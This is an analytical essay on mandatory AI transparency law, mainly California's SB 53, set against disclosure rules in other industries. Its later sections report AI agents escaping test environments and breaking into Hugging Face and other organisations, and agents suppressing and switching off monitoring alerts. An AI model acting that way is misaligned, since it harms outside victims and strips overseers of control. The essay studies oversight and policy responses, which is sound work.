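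A confidential report is easier to defend in court than a public one because the company doesn't have to criticise its product in front of customers or join a public debate, and regulators have long collected private information from companies. But a court may still reject the duty to report. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement for online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content. The state would have received the assessments on request and kept them confidential, but the court objected that companies had to give opinions about which content was harmful. Someone challenging SB 53's quarterly summaries could compare them with those assessments, since many AI risks come from what a model tells its users.

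If the courts strike down a public disclosure duty, outsiders can sometimes still find the information, but slowly. After the Supreme Court's decision on pregnancy centres, a journalist spent more than a year using contracts and tax filings to trace how clinics in Florida operated, according to IBTimes UK's *'Strains Credulity'*. Nobody could reconstruct the results of a secret biology test from such records.

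### Prior restraint

A licence raises another First Amendment problem. Requiring an official's approval before publication is called a prior restraint, and courts are especially reluctant to allow it. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed that publication would endanger national security.

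It is unsettled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech for this purpose. The argument that it does is strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that a mathematician did not need a government licence to publish the source code of his encryption program. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could rule again. In 2001, another federal appeals court held that computer code is speech, but that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

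A company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access has a weaker claim to free-speech protection, because selling access looks more like providing a service. The Cato Institute argues that developing and using AI still involves many kinds of protected expression, and that officials could use broad powers to punish a company whose model they considered "too woke". A licence that depended only on whether a model could build a cyberweapon would be easier to defend than one that let officials consider the model's political answers.

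The procedure would matter too. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must either approve a film promptly or go to court and prove that it should not be shown. If judges applied that standard to AI, Anthropic's draft bill would probably meet it most easily, because a judge decides first. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would be more open to challenge, because the company would have to start the court case.

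## Have disclosure rules changed what companies do in other industries?

A transparency requirement can be inexpensive, mild and constitutional without changing what companies do. Governments have required disclosure in other industries for decades, and researchers have measured how some of the companies responded. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) compares 18 such policies and describes the conditions for disclosure to work. Someone has to read the information and act differently because of it. The company then has to notice, understand why, and change its own conduct in a way that serves the law's purpose. A nutrition label that leads shoppers to buy cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat has changed behaviour without reducing heart disease.

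Many different people can act on what a company discloses. Customers can buy elsewhere, investors can sell their shares, employees can complain or leave, and rivals can advertise better results. Regulators can use the disclosures to decide whom to inspect, and courts can use them as evidence. Fung and colleagues argue that people use new information when it helps them get something they want, reaches them as they make a decision, and is easy to understand.

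American employers must provide a data sheet for each hazardous chemical used at work, but workers understand only about 60% of what the sheets contain, and many can't easily change jobs or persuade a manager to use a different chemical. The rules still had some effect because employers read the sheets too. In a 1992 study by Congress's audit office, 30% of the employers surveyed had switched to less hazardous chemicals because of the information they received.

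### Customers and restaurant grades

Restaurant hygiene grades are much easier to use. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. In January 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County began displaying their health inspection grade (A, B or C) at the entrance, where customers decide whether to go in.

A 2003 study of restaurant hygiene grading by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose by about 5%, customers began to favour cleaner restaurants, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. The hospital result became famous, and nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, have since adopted grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found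 that officials and commentators cited the hospital figure in 61% of the policy debates it identified.

Ho and his co-authors had accepted the figure while designing a trial of grading in Seattle. They later re-examined it using 26 years of hospital records instead of the original five, and found that southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history before the grades came in. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling by 1998. They also fell in neighbouring counties, which had not changed their grading rules. When Ho and his colleagues applied the original method to these counties as if they had introduced grades, they found almost the same benefit.

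Ho and colleagues also found a fault in Jin and Leslie's equation. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive illnesses as a second comparison and assumed that admissions for these and for food-borne illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but the trends differed. Ho and colleagues removed that assumption and tried two better comparisons. One used only southern California as the control group, and the other added campylobacter, a leading cause of food poisoning that Jin and Leslie had left out. In both cases, the effect of grading was no longer distinguishable from zero.

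Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply with the same title. They wrote that admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to the rest of the state, but not significantly relative to the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved restaurants in nearby counties too. That is possible, but the outbreak explains both this pattern and why admissions began to fall years before any restaurant posted a grade. The health benefit therefore looks unproven at best.

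Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers, and nobody in this exchange overturned them. But better scores are useful only if the inspections are reliable. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for its grades to be reliable.

*Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, also found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut diners' purchase intentions by 12% at low-scoring restaurants, relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and a restaurant that received an alert was less likely to get another.

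### Companies that report on themselves

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database, in 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Manufacturers must report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical every factory releases, but the reporting requirement doesn't limit those releases. Factories supply the figures themselves, whereas restaurant grades come from inspectors.

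Releases reported to the US Toxics Release Inventory fell by nearly half in little more than a decade, and federal officials called the inventory one of the country's most successful environmental regulations. Part of the reason may be that chief executives had to sign off on the reports. Some said this made them pay attention to their company's total toxic pollution for the first time.

But the law let companies estimate their releases and change the estimating technique without notice. Fung and colleagues cite research suggesting that some of the decline consisted of "paper reductions", in which a factory changed its method or definitions and kept polluting. Journalists also ranked danger by pounds released, so a company could improve its position by cutting thousands of pounds of a mild solvent while still releasing a few pounds of a potent carcinogen. Some companies did make drastic cuts,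 but the halving of the national total doesn't show how much disclosure contributed, because there is no comparison group and other pollution rules changed over the same years.

Research on drinking water gives a better estimate of the effect of disclosure rules. Under a 1996 law, American water suppliers must give customers an annual report on contaminants and any violations of federal standards. Suppliers with 10,000 or more customers have to mail it, those with 501 to 9,999 can publish it in a newspaper, and the smallest only have to provide it on request. These cut-offs let researchers compare suppliers under different rules. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) followed 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003 and estimated that those required to mail their reports reduced violations by 30–44%. The Transparency Policy Project puts the reduction in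 severe health violations at 40–57%.

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the exercise with national data. They matched similar suppliers on either side of each cut-off and compared how their records changed after the law. Health-related violations fell by about 33%, and the improvement lasted for at least the four years they could observe. They also checked whether suppliers were avoiding bacterial violations by adding extra disinfectant, which kills microbes but creates by-products that may cause cancer and that customers notice less, and found no evidence of this.

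The size of the effect is surprising because the reports were poor. Fung and colleagues thought they did too little to help residents assess risks, since suppliers used different units and formats, and some made the health warnings hard to find. Customers also had little power to punish a bad supplier. Nearly all suppliers are local monopolies, and Baker and colleagues estimate that drinking accounts for only about 3% of household water use, so a supplier would lose little business even if everyone switched to bottled water. Political pressure doesn't seem to explain the improvement either, as suppliers responded similarly regardless of their customers' income or party.

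Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that suppliers found problems by measuring and reporting their own performance, and then fixed them. They could not test this because they had no data on what individual suppliers changed. If they are right, a report can improve safety even when hardly anyone outside the company reads it.

The evidence that recorded violations fell is stronger than the evidence that the water became safer, because the data miss some violations. Federal auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health-related violations to the national database. If large suppliers' violations went missing more often after the law, the improvement would look bigger than it was. Suppliers may also time their sampling to avoid finding a violation, as Bennear and others observed in earlier work. Checking for this nationally would have required paper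 records from more than 46,000 suppliers.

### Investors and mine safety

An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners on 5 April 2010. Congress responded by adding a disclosure rule to that year's Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. Companies registered with the SEC must include their mines' serious safety citations in their financial reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, US companies must also tell investors within four business days in a separate filing.

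The federal mine safety agency had published inspection results on its website since 2000, before a rule required SEC-registered companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, could therefore measure the effect of showing already public information to a new audience. They compared mines belonging to SEC-registered companies with other mines, before and after the rule. Citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% more at the registered companies' mines, and injuries fell by 13% more. Coal mines also became less productive, at a cost of about 0.9% of revenue.

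Another possible explanation is that registered companies were more sensitive to public anger after the disaster. Christensen and colleagues tested this by looking at a 2006 safety law that also followed fatal accidents but covered all mines, and found that registered companies' mines and other mines reacted to it in the same way. The two groups had also followed similar trends for the decade before 2010. These checks don't rule out every other explanation, but together they make the result more convincing than the one for toxic releases.

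Investors did react. When a company filed an imminent-danger notice, its share price fell by 0.41% on average, a loss of $41 million in market value for a company worth $10 billion. Mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertised socially responsible investing. A citation that appeared in a filing had a larger effect than one that appeared only on the agency's website.

Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* later summarized the research and reported the same findings. Burton (2016), in *How Dodd–Frank Mandated Disclosures Harm, Rather than Protect, Investors*, objects to putting such rules, including mine safety disclosures, in securities law. Christensen and colleagues leave open whether the added safety was worth its cost. But unlike the drinking-water studies, they measure harm to people as well as rule-breaking. Government inspectors, who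 visit underground mines at least four times a year, issued the citations, so companies could not improve those figures by changing an estimate.

### Expert readers in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after misunderstanding the same kind of instruction from air traffic control. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

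The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, collects reports of such near misses from pilots, controllers and other aviation workers. The reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish the people who send them. Analysts with aviation experience read the reports, remove the names and alert the aviation authority and the industry to hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but accidents and crimes are not protected.

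Researchers have no estimate of the system's effect comparable to those for mines or water, because it covers the whole country and leaves no control group. Reporting is also voluntary, so a rise in reports may reflect more danger or more candour. The argument for the system is that the recipients understand the reports and can act on them at once. If an analyst learns that crews keep misreading an instruction, the authority can reword it before the mistake causes a fatal accident.

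SB 53 keeps reports confidential, as NASA's aviation reporting system does, but doesn't offer the same immunity. Its reports also come from companies, whereas an airline pilot can report to NASA without asking the airline. Bommasani and colleagues point out that, even without a new AI law, existing regulators could deal with some of the problems that AI incident reports uncover.

### The case that mandated disclosure usually fails

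Two law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, reject mandated disclosure altogether in a 2011 article, "The Failure of Mandated Disclosure", and a 2014 book. Ho and colleagues quote their verdict that disclosure has been a "spectacular failure". Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that people have neither the time nor the expertise to study the information the law requires others to give them. Borrowers sign mortgage papers and patients sign consent forms that they have barely read. Each form may seem reasonable by itself, but nobody can keep up with all of them. Shortening a form helps less than it seems to, because the decision itself is still complicated. Legislators keep adding disclosure requirements anyway, because they cost the government little and provoke little opposition.

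Ben-Shahar and Schneider once called the Los Angeles grades an "emblem of simplification", but they later doubted the fall in hospital admissions. The reanalysis by Ho and colleagues supports those doubts and weakens an example that defenders of disclosure had favoured.

But their argument is mainly about ordinary people facing an unfamiliar decision. It applies less to professionals such as fund managers, who read company filings for a living, or aviation analysts, who may read thousands of incident reports. Even workers do better with expert help. Fung and colleagues note that in every documented case where training and information about chemical hazards improved workers' behaviour, the firm had a union, which may have explained the data to them. The drinking-water results suggest that disclosure can sometimes work even when no outsider is paying attention.

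This reply is persuasive for reports on dangerous AI capabilities, which few members of the public will read. But it doesn't answer the point about legislators, who may still choose disclosure because it is easy to pass, whether or not any expert has the time to read the reports and the power to act on them.

### How frontier AI compares

Disclosure has one advantage in frontier AI, which is that there are few companies. One capable team could read every report from the five to ten American developers, whereas no team could closely study 46,000 water suppliers. Many of the likely readers are specialists, such as government testers and corporate customers' security staff. Those customers can also switch AI suppliers, while households can't switch their tap water supplier.

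Disclosing dangerous capabilities may give AI developers less reason to change their behavior than disclosing safety citations gives mining companies. A citation is bad news for a mining company, but a report that a model can find unknown software flaws also advertises the model. OpenAI sells access to that ability. Investors and customers might reward a developer for the same capability that the disclosure is meant to warn outsiders about. Reports on failed safeguards should produce a more useful reaction, since weak filters don't attract buyers.

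Measurement is the weakest point for disclosure in frontier AI. Federal inspectors apply the same rules to every mine, but AI developers choose their own tests and thresholds, much as factories choose how to estimate their emissions. Astra's score on one biology test depended heavily on how OpenAI counted refusals. A developer could report a "paper reduction" in danger without changing the model, by giving it fewer attempts at each question.

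Developers can be tempted to avoid embarrassing tests, much as published death rates for heart surgery gave doctors a reason to turn away the sickest patients. Research that Ho and colleagues cite concluded that publishing the rates left society worse off for this reason.

An American law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice before closing a plant, but Fung and colleagues found that the notice usually comes too late to change the decision. A transparency report published on the day a model is released has the same weakness. After release, though, a developer that runs the model on its own servers may be able to tighten its filters within days, whereas a carmaker may need three or four years to redesign a vehicle that rolls over too easily.

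If water suppliers improved because they had to examine themselves, AI developers might too. The gain would probably be largest at a company that has done little testing. OpenAI and Anthropic were running elaborate tests before any state required them to report the results, so they have less to learn from a reporting duty. It might still lead executives to look at results they would otherwise have ignored.

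The rarity of the harm makes all of this hard to check. Ho and colleagues realised that even a 20% fall in hospital admissions would be difficult to detect in their Seattle trial, and food poisoning is far more common than AI catastrophes. Suppose critical incidents happen independently, and researchers compare two equally long periods before and after a law. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall at the usual 5% significance level, the number of incidents they need in the first period is roughly

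n ≈ 7.84 × (2 − r) ÷ r²

where r is the proportional reduction. For a 13% reduction, like the one in mine injuries, n is about 870. Even if the law halved the number of incidents, they would need about 47 in the first period. At three incidents a year, that would mean 16 years of records before the law and another 16 after it.

For AI, researchers will have to rely on more frequent warning signs, such as near misses and failed safeguards. Christensen and colleagues could check that fewer citations went along with fewer injuries, but nobody can yet make that check for AI because there have been too few serious harms to compare with the warning signs.

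An effect of the size found in other industries would also be less reassuring for AI. A one-third cut in drinking-water violations is a major achievement. If the annual chance of an AI catastrophe were 3%, the same cut would lower it to 2%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years would fall from about 26% to 18%.

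## What has mandatory transparency shown about AI developers so far?

The studies of mines and water suppliers compared years of records from before and after a disclosure rule. SB 53, the only one of the three state laws already in force, has applied only since 1 January 2026. Since then the public has learned a lot about dangerous behaviour by AI models, but mostly from a victim, the companies' own announcements and a state investigation under older laws. No developer appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53.

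*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, describes SB 53 as a way of producing evidence for later policy. The report came out on 10 November and is mainly a guide for officials who implement such laws. It treats some basic matters as unsettled, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also concludes that California needs to get better at evaluating models and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

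Before the law took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected more bluntly in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. It predicted that enforcement would therefore depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, which was a good forecast of the first year.

### What companies published, and what they would have published anyway

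Developers were publishing most of the documents that SB 53 requires before the law existed. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first versions before the international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where developers made voluntary safety commitments, and the other nine published theirs afterward. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, almost three years before California required one.

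The law led Anthropic to publish a new Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Promises that appear only in the voluntary policy are harder to enforce, although a false public statement about keeping them could still be illegal.

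SB 53 probably makes the most difference to when reports appear. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August. Under SB 53, a similar delay could now cost a large developer up to $1 million. (A company might argue that an experimental release was mainly for evaluation and therefore not a deployment.)

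The law doesn't explain much of the detail in the best reports. OpenAI's system card for Astra included two versions of an awkward biology score, results with and without safeguards, and the findings of outside testers, though a summary would have satisfied SB 53. The law is most responsible for the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, which developers send to the state in confidence.

### How good the frameworks were before the law

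*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 study by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each company received a percentage for each criterion, and the study gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34% and Cohere the lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

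They also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| What the framework should explain | Median score | Score from copying the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| How the company identifies risks, including unfamiliar ones | 16% | 47% |
| How much risk it accepts, and how it measures that risk | 17% | 39% |
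| What safeguards it will use | 21% | 54% |
| Who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in the last row, perhaps because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while nobody has fully worked out how to measure the risk of an AI model. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero.

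No company scored 25% or higher on defining how much risk it would tolerate. To meet the study's standard, companies have to specify both how severe a harm would be and how likely it may be. OpenAI's definition of severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries covers severity, but not whether the company would accept a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-million chance of that harm. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. For loss of control, they tended to describe research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use.

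These grades assess documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. SaferAI's staff also helped to write the standard they graded against. Someone who thinks AI developers should not yet have to resemble nuclear plant operators will find the 18% figure less alarming. The comparison among companies is harder to dismiss, because it shows where a company leaves out something a rival has already managed.

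SB 53 addresses one problem the study found. Some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and readers without a log of changes could not easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. Since January, the law has required large developers to publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. It does less about phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", which most of the companies used for important actions such as pausing development. Commitments worded this way are so loose that a company can hardly break them.

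The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 indicators, many of which concern training data, computing power and the effects of a model after release. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The fall in the average is partly due to the researchers changing some indicators and adding companies. IBM's score also shows that the index measures something other than openness about catastrophic risk, since IBM does not build the most capable models.

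Both gradings came out in the month before SB 53 took effect, so they describe conditions before the law and can't be evidence that it failed.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first of its models that it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, gives both sides.

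OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for models with high cyber capability, to stop them from deceiving their developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI answered that it needed them only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed out that it had explained its reading in the system card.

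Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. It is hard to settle the matter from the system card, because OpenAI wrote it for the release in question. OpenAI complied if the card only explained what the framework had always meant. If the card changed the rule, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a revised framework with a justification within 30 days, and until then the company arguably had to follow the old text.

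The dispute is also about evidence. OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project argued that this evidence could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone. Even under a clearer rule, OpenAI would still have judged whether its own model met the condition.

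The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It appears to have announced no finding since, so other companies still don't know how strictly California will interpret a framework. The complaint has not settled what would count as a violation, which Stelling and colleagues had described as legally unclear in December.

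Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The accusation is unproven, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's conduct, but it is better evidence of how the law can work. The Midas Project compared two documents of a kind that OpenAI already published routinely, and SB 53 made the dispute a question of legal liability rather than just a broken promise.

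### What California's officials have made public

The state was not fully ready when the law took effect. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a February 2026 guide for company lawyers, said that the Office of Emergency Services had released contact details but not its official reporting system. The office has since opened an online portal. The guide also advised companies to write their own definition of "discover", because the deadline for reporting an incident starts at discovery and the act doesn't define the word.

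Outsiders can't use the incident reports to judge the companies because the reports are confidential. Even the versions sent to legislators and the governor may contain redactions (CalMatters, 2025). The first annual summary is due in 2027, and until then the public can't tell whether there have been a few reports or none.

The office seems to be hiring people who could understand what it receives. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, has since joined the office. The companies recruit from the same small group. Another of the report's writers now works at Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has gone to OpenAI.

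In February, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said it was too soon to judge the law after only a month (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). He thought then that it would make a good national standard. The events of July tested the law much harder than the Codex complaint had.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The best-documented incident is the attack on Hugging Face by agents running on OpenAI models. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and from press accounts:

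- **11–13 July:** The agents, which OpenAI was testing for hacking skill, get out of their test environment and break into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that it has detected and contained an intrusion by an AI agent. It does not yet know whose.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible.
- **21 July:** OpenAI tells the public.
- **26 August:** OpenAI publishes its technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, publish theirs the same day.

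OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the attack to the public one day after it worked out what had happened, sooner than either SB 53 or New York's 72-hour rule would have required. If SB 53 had covered the attack, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it, and that report would have been confidential. If New York's rule had been in force, the deadline would have been 23 July.

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to notice that its own agents were involved, four days after the victim had gone public. cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has stressed this delay. He also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped before they reached Hugging Face. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't address slow detection, because a company that monitors its models poorly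 gets more time to report. New York's deadline is somewhat better because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start it.

SB 53 did not require a report on the attack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reports that the law, a narrower replacement for SB 1047, missed the attack, which Wiener called a mistake. According to the article, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and the losses were far below those in the law's definition of a catastrophe.

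The act also doesn't require developers to warn a company that their model has broken into its systems. OpenAI later said it had notified the organisations affected by its incidents. By the time it publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident, the two companies were working together, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI for the collaboration.

Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* collects other reactions. Some observers praised OpenAI's frankness, but David Krueger, who founded the advocacy group Evitable, saw nothing to celebrate in a company admitting it had endangered people. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to calling the models "rogue", since they were pursuing a high test score as instructed, with tools OpenAI had given them. Her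 objection affects what a reporting law should cover. If developers had to report only when they "lose control" of a model, there would be room to dispute whether a model that follows its instructions too zealously is out of control. A duty to report any unauthorised access would avoid that dispute.

Other developers had similar incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the first in April, according to Anadolu Agency. At least three months passed between the first breach and the announcement. That delay doesn't show whether Anthropic kept quiet or found out late, and only keeping quiet would be a failure of disclosure. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, Reuters reported. Meta announced a breakout within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and cash.ch reports that Google's AI had also entered another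 company's systems during tests.

None of these breakouts triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which draws on reporting by Politico. Several companies came forward within about ten days, which suggests that OpenAI's announcement prompted the others to check their own records or made silence look riskier. Either would be an effect of voluntary rather than mandatory disclosure.

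More incidents came out as OpenAI reviewed its models' activity. In late September, it disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A lawsuit that California filed in November alleges that OpenAI's models had also obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, before the attack on Hugging Face.

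In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This looks closer to a reportable incident than the attack on Hugging Face. Under SB 53, an incident can be reportable if a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, even if nobody gets hurt. OpenAI might argue that an agent can switch off an alert without deceiving anyone. Any report it filed is confidential.

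The quarterly summaries gave the state another chance to learn of these problems early. On the default schedule, two were due before the July attack. The Next Web describes a breakout by OpenAI's agents that went on for months before the attack. OpenAI would have had to mention the breakout only if it had assessed the catastrophic risk involved. It had not noticed the breakout, so it can't have assessed that risk.

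### The attorney general turns to older laws

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and, at the end of September, served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, 118 days after the company's announcement.

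The suit claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and created a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that endangers a community. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and misled the public about its precautions. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that its response to the attack has been "extensive and transparent". No court has yet ruled on the claims.

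During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. Bonta's office learned of them by asking specific questions with legal force behind them, after months of general reporting duties under SB 53 had not made them public.

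Bonta's office says that OpenAI has not answered all its detailed questions despite the subpoena, so the full scale of the problem is unknown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to.

The older laws also offer a remedy that SB 53 lacks for unsafe testing. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The fines he seeks are small by comparison, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both of the named OpenAI entities, the total would be

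80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is less than half the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count very differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as a violation.

To use SB 53's ban on false statements, Bonta would have had to show that OpenAI's statements concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with its framework. That may be why he chose laws with no such condition. The Unfair Competition Law also covers practices that are illegal under other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support that claim.

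The absence of penalties under SB 53 probably has more to do with what the act covers than with unwillingness to confront AI companies, although California had a financial reason to be lenient. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

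### Europe's first steps

OpenAI's position in the European Union was different. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the AI Act but that similar incidents in the future may not be. One reason is that the act also defines a serious incident largely by its consequences, such as death, serious harm to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. An intrusion that the victim contains quickly might cause none of these.

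When OpenAI told the public about the attack, the European Commission could not yet enforce the duty to report. Any report to the Commission's AI Office is confidential, as reports are in California.

The Commission sent its first binding requests for information in August 2026, the month it gained the power to do so. Such a request is more like Bonta's subpoena than a transparency report, because the authority chooses the questions. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can face the same maximum fine as one that breaks the act's other duties. A request does not mean the Commission has found a breach.

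### How much the law itself has changed

Some changes follow from SB 53 almost by definition. Without it, large developers would not send California quarterly summaries or owe the public a justification when they weaken a framework. Anthropic would have had no reason to write a compliance framework for California. The law also gave the Midas Project's complaint its legal force.

It is much harder to show that SB 53 has made any developer test more carefully or protect its models better. The companies with the most detailed reports were already publishing them. OpenAI changed its safeguards in August after the Hugging Face attack, which the law did not cover. The European Code of Practice took effect at nearly the same time and is more demanding, so a company that improved its framework in 2026 may have done so to comply with the Code.

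Researchers could learn more by grading the current frameworks against the same 65 criteria. If large developers in California had improved since December 2025 and companies too small for SB 53's heavier duties had not, the law would be a plausible cause. Cohere might serve as one comparison, if its revenue is still below $500 million. The original study covered only twelve companies, so the result would be suggestive at best. It would be more persuasive if the improvement appeared mainly where SB 53 requires something the European Code does not, such as publishing the reasons for a change to a framework.

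## Is transparency enough?

Every side of this debate can cite something from SB 53's first year. People who think even mandatory reporting is unnecessary can point out that California's attorney general took action against OpenAI under older laws. Those who think reporting is too weak can note that the act did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Others still consider reporting the right rule for now, because nobody knows how to write a better one.

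### Self-policing and existing law

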